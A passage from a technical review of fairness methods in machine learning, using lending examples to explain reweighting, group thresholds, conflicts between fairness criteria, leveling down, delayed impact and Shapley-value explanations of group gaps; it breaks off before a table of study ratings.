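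The correlations are more informative than the paper's significance tests, which mark rankings as different whenever the data cannot rule out a correlation of zero. The infection data has only seven inputs, so the tests marked even the random forest's rankings as different, despite their correlation of 0.93. For the infection network, the change in ranking is also weak evidence of how fairness affects explanations, because the constrained network hardly detected anything.

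### Changing the data first

A lender can also reweight its records once, before training. Agarwal and colleagues describe a method by Kamiran and Calders that chooses weights to remove any statistical link between group and label. In the lender's trial, 60 of 100 people in group A repaid and 40 of 100 in group B did. To make repayment equally common in both groups, the lender would give each repayer in group A and each defaulter in group B a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each defaulter in group A and each repayer in group B a weight of 50/40, or 1.25.

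Reweighting takes one training run and works with many kinds of model. But the lender sets the weights before knowing what the model will decide, and equal base rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal approval rates. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, reweighting lost little accuracy for the fairness it achieved but often left substantial disparity.

Adriaensen and colleagues build an assumption about the bias into training, rather than a fairness criterion. In their example, a lender refuses 10% of the residents of a poor neighborhood who could repay, because of bias. If the model gives a resident an 80% chance of being able to repay, a small program multiplies this by 0.9 to predict a 72% chance that the records show an approval. Training compares the 72% with the recorded label. After training, the lender removes the multiplication and uses the 80% for its decisions. This improved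 fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels, but the developer needs a good estimate of the bias. The method cannot reliably learn the 10% and the model together, because different combinations of the two fit the records equally well.

### Group thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a way to achieve equalized odds without retraining. The lender keeps its scores and chooses a separate threshold for each group. For demographic parity, it could lower the threshold in group B until both groups had the same approval rate.

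Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates have to match. In the lender's trial, group A had a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.30, while group B had 0.45 and 0.10. Suppose a lower threshold would give group B rates of 0.75 and 0.50. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant in group B to choose between the old threshold and the lower one, the group's rates average 0.60 and 0.30, the same as group A's.

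The lender would then approve 24 repayers and 18 defaulters in group B, instead of 18 and 6. Accuracy in the group would fall from 72% to 66%, and the lender would lose $6,000 instead of making $3,000. The method searches for the pair of rates with the lowest loss and might find a better pair than this one, but it can only use rates that the scores allow in every group.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows how to find the best thresholds when the lender accepts a small gap. In one of its examples, a tolerance of 0.05 made the lottery unnecessary. The lender still has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the law may forbid using that information.

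### Which method costs the least accuracy

Researchers long assumed that setting a separate decision threshold for each group must sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily. Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to this method. In many of them, researchers required it to achieve exact equality between groups while allowing other methods a small gap, or compared methods that started from models of different quality.

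Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They first found the thresholds that made each model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They then took the most accurate model and set new group thresholds for a range of tolerances for equalized-odds violation. At every level of violation, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

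On three of the five main census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. But the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Cruz and Hardt studied only tabular data, where ordinary models may already be close to the best possible, and their result may not hold for images or text.

Contrary to Cruz and Hardt's conclusion, Ferrara writes that methods applied during training typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because they optimize both together. For tabular data, Cruz and Hardt's experiments are stronger evidence than this general argument. Developers still seem to use these methods often. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software (2025)* found them in 44.8% of the GitHub projects it examined, and fairness constraints in 20.7%.

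Methods applied during training also show only modest results in newer benchmarks. *Where to Intervene? (2026)* tested fairness methods on artificial records designed to protect the privacy of real people. Among the methods applied during training, only the reductions method consistently improved fairness. It improved fairness less than methods applied before or after training did, but it preserved accuracy well.

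Group thresholds can also widen the demographic parity gap they are meant to reduce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied them to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 0.2, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it was initially below 0.05.

Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured the gap. One test set contained a single Native American defendant, whose outcome alone could determine the largest gap between groups. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was a random forest that had memorized its training data, so thresholds chosen on the same data did not suit new people. Those thresholds widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, whereas thresholds chosen on separate data reduced it to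 0.007.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the model. On data about law students, thresholds removed at least 96% of the gap for three types of model, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for boosted trees, 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for the random forest. Part of this loss may be unrelated to fairness, because Narla chose thresholds for balanced accuracy, which weights the positive and negative classes equally, while the original models used a standard cutoff.

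### Who gains and who loses when a gap closes

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean the disadvantaged group is better off. In one of Zafar and colleagues' experiments, the constraint led models to predict high incomes for more women and fewer men. In another, the models predicted which bank customers would open a deposit account, and the constraint narrowed the gap only by reducing favorable predictions for the better-placed age groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma (2025)* cites similar findings for image and text models, where fairness methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

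Narla found an extreme case in consumer loans, where boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Using separate thresholds for each income group brought the ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every group. Only 20% of borrowers in the data actually defaulted.

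## What a fairness formula leaves out

Narla's thresholds for consumer loans could overpredict default in every income group because the criterion only compared the groups with each other and set no limit on the rates themselves. A lender could add such a limit, but only after someone noticed the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations because of gaps like this one.

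### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A lender with few records from group B is uncertain about that group's repayment rate, but it can calculate a margin of error. If nobody at the lender has asked whether the model penalizes maternity leave, the lender's description of the task is incomplete, and there is no margin of error to calculate for the omission.

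A fairness formula can be incomplete in two ways. People's idea of a fair loan decision may be too abstract to write down in full. And even if a lender protects specific groups, the model may have biases that nobody considered. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. Their gender bias was unintended and became apparent only afterwards. Explanations are one way to show the effects of these gaps, so that a person can judge what the formula does not cover.

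They also concede that fairness researchers have formalized their criteria, and that rigorous research has flourished "without the need for interpretability". They claim both that formulas leave things out and that explanations help people see what is missing. Later work strongly supports the first claim, but the second is less certain because researchers found several of the gaps described below by counting or by algebra, without explaining any model.

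### Criteria that cannot hold together

Fairness goals can conflict even when people state them exactly. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in group B would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90% of the people who would repay, and its precision, the share of approved people who repay, is also 90%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 72 | 54 |
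| Approved, defaulted | 8 | 6 |
| Refused, repaid | 8 | 6 |
| Refused, defaulted | 12 | 34 |
| Share of defaulters approved | 40% | 15% |

The 72 approved repayers in group A make up 90% of its approvals, so there must be 80 approvals, of which 8 went to defaulters. Group A has only 20 defaulters, so the model wrongly approves 40% of them. In group B it wrongly approves 6 of 40, or 15%. Chouldechova gives the general formula, in which p is the base rate:

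false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.15 for group B. Retraining cannot make these two rates equal while the other figures stay the same. The lender could raise group B's rate to 40% by approving 16 of its defaulters instead of 6. But then only 54 of the 70 approved applicants in group B would repay, and precision would fall to 77%.

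The formula explains a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Because base rates differed between the two groups in this data, the unequal error rates followed from predictive parity. The formula does not determine which criterion a court should prefer, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

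Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group, repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters to have the same average score in both groups. Call these two averages r and d. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so this equation must hold for both groups:

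p = p × r + (1 − p) × d

If the base rate p is 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the only solution is r = 1 and d = 0, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. The proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a loan officer's estimates.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. Suppose the lender in the example raised the threshold for group A, turning away four more defaulters and two more repayers. Group A would then have a true positive rate of 87.5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a precision of 95%, all within five points of group B's 90%, 15% and 90%. Bell and colleagues counted the possible combinations of rates and found many within this tolerance when base rates differ by less than 20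 points.

Their results on real data were mixed. In employment records from New York, they could satisfy all three criteria across four racial groups, whatever share of people they selected. In results from a Ukrainian language exam, where the predicted outcome occurred for 4.3% of female and 10.7% of male students, they could not satisfy all three at any share. The criteria are easier to satisfy together when base rates are near 50% than when they are near zero. The search also used the known outcomes, so it shows only that a suitable selection exists. A lender would have to find one using only the applicants' inputs.

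Smola and Smola (2026) come closer to proving Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about biases that nobody considered in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They treat a criterion as a comparison between two group averages. For example, the approval rate is the average of a quantity that is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one. They prove that if the groups' inputs are distributed differently, some other quantity will always have different averages, however many such criteria a model satisfies. This is true even when base rates are equal.

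But the extra quantity can come from a very broad class of functions of the inputs, and people may not care about it. In the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria captured so much of the difference between black and white defendants that the rest was too small to measure. Smola and Smola recommend deliberately choosing criteria for the people a model affects.

### Groups within groups

A model can satisfy a criterion for each group and fail badly on combinations of groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a model that approves only black men and white women. With 100 people in each combination, its approvals are:

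| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| White | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

A lending model can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex while refusing every black woman and every white man. If repayment is unrelated to race and sex, the model can also satisfy equal opportunity for each attribute.

According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study found that common fairness methods, including reweighting and adjustments after training, often produced models that met constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes. Bell and colleagues add that base rates differ at least as much between these combinations as between the broader groups, which worsens the conflict between fairness criteria.

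An auditor could check every combination, but ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 of them. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a large family of subgroups for violations is as hard as a learning problem that can be intractable in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often solve such problems well enough. Kearns and colleagues therefore set up training as a game between an Auditor algorithm, which looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, and a Learner algorithm, which looks for an accurate model that reduces the violations found so far. On data about crime in American communities, this method approximately equalized false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes.

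The Auditor needs only protected attributes, decisions and outcomes to find a subgroup that nobody had thought of. This is a strong reply to the claim that detecting unforeseen bias requires explanations. But the Auditor searches only among recorded attributes and tests only the chosen criterion.

Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the subgroup made up of everyone it misclassified, so an audit has to limit which subgroups it checks. Rates measured in small subgroups also vary by chance. If a model approves half of all people of a certain kind, the approval rate in a sample of 20 of them will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Ferrara warns that auditors who compare such rates with a fixed cutoff will raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and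 show the smallest disparity an auditor could detect in each group.

### Equality by making a group worse off

A gap also closes when the better-off group does worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this leveling down. It describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. For example, if 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, the system might flag 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients.

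The hospital first flags more of the Black patients whose predicted risk is uncertain. This finds ten more future cancers, but flagging any more patients would cause too many false alarms. The hospital now finds 70 future cancers among Black patients and 80 among white patients. It can still achieve equal opportunity by telling ten of the white patients who will develop cancer that they are at low risk, but this doesn't help any Black patients.

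Leveling down results from seeking equality between groups with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is unsure about it, and both groups have such decisions. Reaching equality only by raising the worse-off group would mean also changing decisions the model is more confident about. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and others that changing decisions in both groups is optimal for a calibrated model.

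They also ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit that includes the reductions method. Requiring demographic parity or equal true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. When true negative rates had to be equal, men gained and women lost. Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which hides such losses because a reader cannot tell which group's rate changed. Publishing each group's rate would solve this without any explanation of the model.

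Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap with a minimum rate for every group:

minimize L(f) subject to true positive rate ≥ 0.70 in each group

The cancer system would meet this condition with rates of 70% and 80%. Somebody has to choose the minimum, though, and it has no obvious value, whereas the obvious target for a gap is zero. The proposal also helps less when places are limited. A hospital program with 100 places cannot admit more patients from one group without admitting fewer from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing for the worse-off group. In the Fairlearn example, one group's rate rose as the other's fell, so it is unclear whether the losses were of this kind.

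### Labels that are wrong for one group

Equalized odds and predictive parity both assume the recorded outcome is correct. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that equalized odds depends on reliable outcomes, which are not always available.

In the earlier loan example, the officers' biased refusals left only 40 of group B's 60 repayers with good labels. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels. But it approves all 60 repayers in group A and only 40 of the 60 in group B.

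Demographic parity ignores the labels and would compare approval rates of 60% and 40%. The rates would be the same if only 40 people in group B could really repay, so the lender cannot use them to distinguish prejudice from a real difference between the groups. An explanation of the model might reveal that it relies on postcode, but the lender would still need other evidence to know whether postcode predicts default or only the officers' refusals. Researchers likewise needed separate health records to find the problem in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost.

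ProbLog4Fairness, a method from Adriaensen and colleagues, builds an estimate of the bias into training, which offers a way to avoid choosing a fairness criterion. They first tested it on artificial data, where they knew the true rate of bias and gave that rate to the method. The method came close to the accuracy and fairness of a network trained on correct labels. When the groups really differed, it kept that difference, whereas methods based on demographic parity removed it. With a true bias rate of 30%, small errors in the estimate did little harm.

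A second test used records of 856 students. In earlier research, people primed to be biased against male students had guessed from each student's details whether the student had passed an exam. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on these guesses and tested them on the real exam results. Their method predicted the results better than the other fairness methods, though not as well as a network trained on the real results. When they scored the models against the biased guesses instead, the other methods looked better. A lender that tests its models on biased records could therefore choose the wrong model.

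In a third test, on celebrity photographs, the method reduced the effect of labeling errors associated with three attributes, such as whether a person was smiling. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for one, so a developer who describes only part of the bias can expect some of it to remain.

These tests gave the method an advantage, because the researchers took the bias rates from correct labels that a lender usually lacks. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that a sample of 184 people from the disadvantaged group whose correct label is favorable would be enough to estimate the rate of wrongful refusals to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. A lender could find such people by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. The lender would still have to decide which differences between the groups count as bias. The student experiment, for instance,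 treats exam results as fair and ignores any earlier disadvantage that affected them.

### A constraint that holds only in training

A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and violate it on new people. A large neural network can memorize its training records, which brings its error rate on them to zero in every group. Equalized odds then holds in training even if the constraint had no effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review of fairness methods for image recognition in which none of the published methods had been tested for error rates on data kept out of training. They think the apparent gains in fairness probably came from models getting worse in general. Narla's random forest had a similar problem until its thresholds were set using separate data.

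Testing on separate data is not enough if the population later changes. Suppose half of each group repays, and the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Both approval rates are 50%. Then a large employer closes, and repayment in group B falls to 30%. If the model's error rates stay the same, group B's approval rate becomes:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The model now violates demographic parity by 12 points. Its precision in group B has also dropped from 80% to 63%, so it no longer satisfies predictive parity. Equalized odds still holds, but only because the example keeps the error rates fixed. If the closure also lowered the incomes of people who would still repay, the model might refuse more of them, and equalized odds would fail too. The lender has to keep measuring these rates for as long as it uses the model.

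### What happens after the decision

All the criteria so far describe the moment of decision, but a loan also changes the borrower's later prospects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this through credit scores, which rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 60 points and defaulting lowers it by 90. A loan then raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 60%. The lender needs a chance above two thirds to make a profit, so loans between those two thresholds would help the borrower but lose the lender money. The table shows what happens as the lender approves more of the 100 applicants in group B, starting with the safest.

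| Total approved | Repayment chance of those added | Average score change in group B | Lender's profit from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | +9.0 | $6,000 |
| 40 | 65% | +9.75 | $5,750 |
| 65 | 30% | −1.5 | −$8,000 |

With no fairness constraint, the lender approves 30% of group B. If it approves 65% of group A, demographic parity may lead it to approve 65% of group B too, and the extra defaults would lower group B's average score. The lender could instead approve fewer people in group A, but if group B is small, turning away profitable borrowers in group A would cost more than making the extra loans to group B. Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity can cause this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

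Equal opportunity can also lower the group's scores by requiring too many loans. In other cases it leads to fewer loans than no constraint would, because the lender already approves a larger share of repayers in the disadvantaged group. When the lender's losses from default are large enough relative to the borrower's, as in this example, maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score. Both criteria can also help, and are more likely to when the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay. If the last 25 people in the table really had a 70% chance of repaying, approving them would raise the group's average score.

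Liu and colleagues tested the theory on American credit scores from 2003, and the results agreed with it. But they assumed the score changes, so the experiment does not show what happened to real borrowers. Their main model also treats a refusal as harmless and covers only one round of lending.

They suggest that a lender could choose its policy by the consequences instead of by a fairness criterion:

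maximize the average score change in group B subject to lost profit ≤ δ

If the lender is willing to give up $250, it approves 40 people in group B, which makes this the best of the three policies for that group. The policy avoids loans that are likely to hurt the borrower, but it doesn't limit the difference between groups A and B. It also works only as well as the lender can predict a loan's effect on the borrower's credit score, and someone has to decide that credit scores are a good enough measure of how borrowers fare.

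The lender can combine both approaches. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes training a model to be as accurate as possible while meeting constraints on delayed impact, and ordinary fairness constraints if the application needs them. The lender would first need records of what happened to people after its earlier decisions.

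## Finding bias by scoring input features

A lender that finds a gap between two groups still has to work out which inputs produce it. Feature attributions, the most common tool for this, explain one applicant's score at a time, so the lender needs a further step to explain the gap.

### How the Shapley value works

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When researchers use it to explain a model, the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

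φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The function v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the other inputs take the values of randomly chosen applicants. The second bracket is the change in this average when input i also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

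Suppose a model scores applicants on two inputs, stable income and a clean payment record. It gives 0.8 to those who have both and 0.4 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a stable income, half have a clean record, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 0.5. One applicant has a stable income but has missed a payment, and scores 0.4.

| Applicant's values used | Average score v |
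|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Stable income | 0.6 |
| Missed payment | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.4 |

If income comes first, it adds 0.1 and the missed payment then subtracts 0.2. If the missed payment comes first, it subtracts 0.1 and income then changes nothing. Each order has a weight of one half:

Income: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = +0.05

Payment record: ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × (−0.1) = −0.15

The two values add up to −0.10, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Shapley values always add up to this difference. The number of sets doubles with each extra input and passes a billion at 30 inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The best-known software is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

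LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead fits a simple model around one applicant. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the original model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the real record. It then fits the results with a linear formula that uses few inputs, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. The analyst has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and this choice can change the explanation.

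### Splitting a gap between groups

Suppose the lender uses this formula, in which each input is 1 for applicants who have it and 0 for the rest:

score = 0.4 + 0.3 × stable income + 0.2 × favored postcode

| | Group A | Group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 60% | 50% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Favored postcode | 80% | 30% | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

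The protected attribute is not an input, so it contributes zero. For more complicated formulas, Lundberg's 2020 workshop paper *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* proposes averaging each input's Shapley values within each group and subtracting one average from the other. In the example, if the groups are the same size, 55% of all applicants have the favored postcode. The postcode input's Shapley value is 0.2 × 0.45 = +0.09 for people who have the favored postcode and 0.2 × (−0.55) = −0.11 for people who don't. These values average +0.05 in group A and −0.05 in group B, so the contribution is again 0.10.

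Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, build the gap into the quantity that the Shapley formula divides up. They replace each person's score f(x) with:

g(x) = f(x)/p_A for a member of group A

g(x) = −f(x)/p_B for a member of group B

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the data. Averaging g over everyone gives group A's average score minus group B's. When the method swaps in other people's inputs, it keeps the person's real group, so the sign and the divisor stay the same. The feature scores add up to the gap, which is 0.13 in the example. Because the divisor is constant for each person, they equal Lundberg's differences. Begley and colleagues also adapt the weights to other criteria, such as equal opportunity, for which they compare only people whose true outcome is favorable.

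Dividing the gap in scores among the features may not explain the gap in approvals. The two gaps are equal if the lender approves people at random, with a probability equal to their score. But with its usual threshold of two thirds, the lender approves everyone with a stable income, who scores 0.7 or 0.9, and refuses everyone else, who scores 0.4 or 0.6. The approval rates are then 60% and 50%. Postcode accounts for more than three quarters of the gap in scores but doesn't affect any decision. To explain approvals, the lender has to apply the method to the decisions, coded as 1 and 0.

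The split also doesn't show whether the lender has a good reason to use an input. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each input's contribution to the gap with its contribution to accuracy. They tried this on a neural network that used American census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input and was also a major source of the gap between men and women. Someone still has to decide whether that accuracy justifies using marital status.

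### A low score for the protected attribute

Deck and colleagues argue that low importance of the protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity, though some researchers have treated it as a guarantee. It is not sufficient because other inputs can act as proxies. In the postcode example, the attribute has zero importance, but the groups' average scores differ by 0.13 because postcode is a proxy for group membership. Nor is it necessary. If the lender adds 0.13 to the score of everyone in group B, the gap disappears, but group membership now contributes −0.13, which is larger in magnitude than the contribution of either other input.

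Begley and colleagues deliberately produced the first kind of failure. They trained their income network, which had a gap of 0.193, further with a penalty for changing its output when a person's recorded sex changed. The score for sex fell to zero, but the gap only fell to 0.184, and the new network made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98% of the test records. The contributions of marital status and family relationship had grown to replace that of sex.

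They describe their method as robust to such manipulation because the total of the feature scores cannot fall unless the gap shrinks. This is true, but an auditor can calculate the total without any explanation. The method contributes the split of that total between inputs, and the extra training changed this split substantially while leaving nearly all the decisions the same.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

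An attribute the model doesn't use may still get a nonzero score, depending on how missing inputs are filled in. The calculations so far used the marginal version, which fills them in with values from randomly chosen applicants. This can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The conditional version takes the missing values only from applicants who have the same known values.

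The two versions can give different results when inputs are correlated. Suppose the score is 0.4 + 0.2 × favored postcode, without income, and group membership is listed as an input but not used in the formula. The average score is 0.51. In the conditional version, knowing that an applicant belongs to group B lowers the expected score to 0.46, because only 30% of the group has the favored postcode. Once the postcode is known, group membership doesn't change the expected score. The Shapley value of group membership is therefore ½ × (−0.05) + ½ × 0 = −0.025 in group B and, likewise, +0.025 in group A.

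| Contribution to the gap | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 0 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The marginal version shows which inputs the formula uses, so an auditor can use it to check whether the lender's formula refers to ethnicity. The conditional version shows which inputs carry information about the score, and can reveal that the formula relies on a proxy. Begley and colleagues call the conditional version more natural but present their method with the marginal one, because it is more common. A lender could report either number for the same model, so an auditor needs to know which version the lender used.

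Neither version can establish parity in general. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that a zero for the protected attribute guarantees parity if the model is linear and its inputs are independent. They also give a counterexample with dependent inputs, which can be applied to a lender. Suppose a single input determines the lender's score, which is 0.3 or 0.7 equally often for members of group A and 0.4 or 0.6 equally often for members of group B. Both groups average 0.5, so both versions assign zero to group membership. With a threshold of two thirds, the lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

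### Contributions that cancel

Suppose the lender replaces income with long job tenure:

score = 0.4 + 0.2 × favored postcode + 0.2 × long job tenure

As before, 80% of group A and 30% of group B have the favored postcode. For job tenure, the figures are 30% and 80%, and the two inputs are unrelated within each group. Postcode contributes +0.10 to the gap and tenure contributes −0.10. In both groups, 24% of applicants score 0.8, 62% score 0.6 and 14% score 0.4, so the approval rates are equal at any threshold. Only splitting the gap by input shows that postcode lowers group B's average score relative to group A's and that tenure offsets the difference.

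This also happens in real models. When Begley and colleagues corrected their income network to satisfy demographic parity, the contributions of sex and family relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other inputs.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley value in two stages. The first treats the groups as players and divides a measure such as the overall true positive rate between them. The second divides each group's part among the inputs. This can help a lender avoid leveling down, which means narrowing the gap between groups by lowering both groups' rates. Reducing the influence of income would have that effect if income raises both rates but raises men's more. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence would lower men's rate and raise women's.

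One test used census income records and a combination of five classifiers with four inputs. The true positive rate was 24.1 percentage points higher for men than for women. The table divides this gap among the inputs in two ways. The equal surplus rule gives each input what it contributes alone, plus an equal share of the remainder.

| Input | Shapley value | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 | +40.9 |
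| Weekly hours | +14.0 | +10.9 |
| Education | +3.4 | −7.6 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −20.1 |
| Total | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Age contributes almost twice as much under the second rule, and education changes sign, though neither figure for education is statistically distinguishable from zero. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use a majority vote of five such rules to decide whether each input contributes to the gap. This makes the conclusion less dependent on any one rule, but it doesn't show which rule measures the size of each contribution correctly.

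Marital status narrows the gap in this study, but Begley and colleagues found that it widened the gap in similar records. They used a different model with more inputs and compared average scores for everyone, while the newer study compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000. Whether an input appears to widen or narrow the gap can therefore depend on the analysis.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues then adjusted the decisions using the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues, which reduced the gap to about 2 points. Their figures imply that men's true positive rate fell from about 84% to 69% while women's rose from 60% to 66%, so most of the reduction came from missing more high-earning men.

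### Predicting the group from the explanations

Mougan and colleagues turn cancellation into a test, which they call Equal Treatment. A model passes if its explanations contain no information about people's groups. The test has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, or take a finished model.
2. Compute Shapley values for the people in a second part, leaving out any value for the protected attribute.
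3. Train another model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these values.
4. Score the inspector on a third part, using the same ranking measure that Ceccon and colleagues used for the strength of proxies, on which pure guessing gives 0.5.

Shapley values add up to the score, apart from a constant. If they contain no information about the group, the score can't contain any either, so a model that truly passes also satisfies demographic parity. But a model can satisfy demographic parity and still fail. In the job-tenure example, an inspector that used only the scores would get 0.5, because the scores have the same distribution in both groups. An inspector that used the Shapley values could reach about 0.85, because a person whose score is raised by postcode and lowered by tenure is probably in group A.

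In an experiment with 10,000 artificial records, Mougan and colleagues made one input increasingly correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector separated the groups better as the correlation grew, but only when the outcome depended on that input. Otherwise it stayed near 0.5, while a similar test on the inputs themselves wrongly indicated bias. In census data, the inspector separated racial groups better using explanations than using predictions alone, and education stood out as a proxy.

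The test doesn't require true outcomes, so a lender can run it before knowing who will repay. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) also compares explanations of the training data with explanations of new data to detect changes in how a model responds to the people it now scores.

Like demographic parity, Equal Treatment does not account for whether a difference between groups is justified. If a lender considered only whether applicants had a stable income, and 60% of group A and 50% of group B did, an inspector would score 0.55. With enough applicants, the lender would fail the test even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

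### Flaws that nobody suspected

Someone who reads a list of feature scores still has to recognize which inputs are a problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations reveal flaws people don't already know about. They used image models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. To create a flaw, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They counted a model as flawed if making the same change to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category, and as sound if none of the changes moved more than 10%.

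They then produced heat maps with four feature attribution methods and measured how similar the maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hospital tag in the bone-age task.

| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Flawed model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 |
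| Flawed and sound models on an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can confirm an engineer's suspicion about the tag if the engineer supplies a tagged image. But the second row shows that they also partly highlight the tag when the model doesn't rely on it. The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the flaw did change the maps, but engineers rarely have a sound copy of their model for comparison. With the blurred background, all the methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

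A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, gives more direct evidence. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible flaws. The table shows the median ratings.

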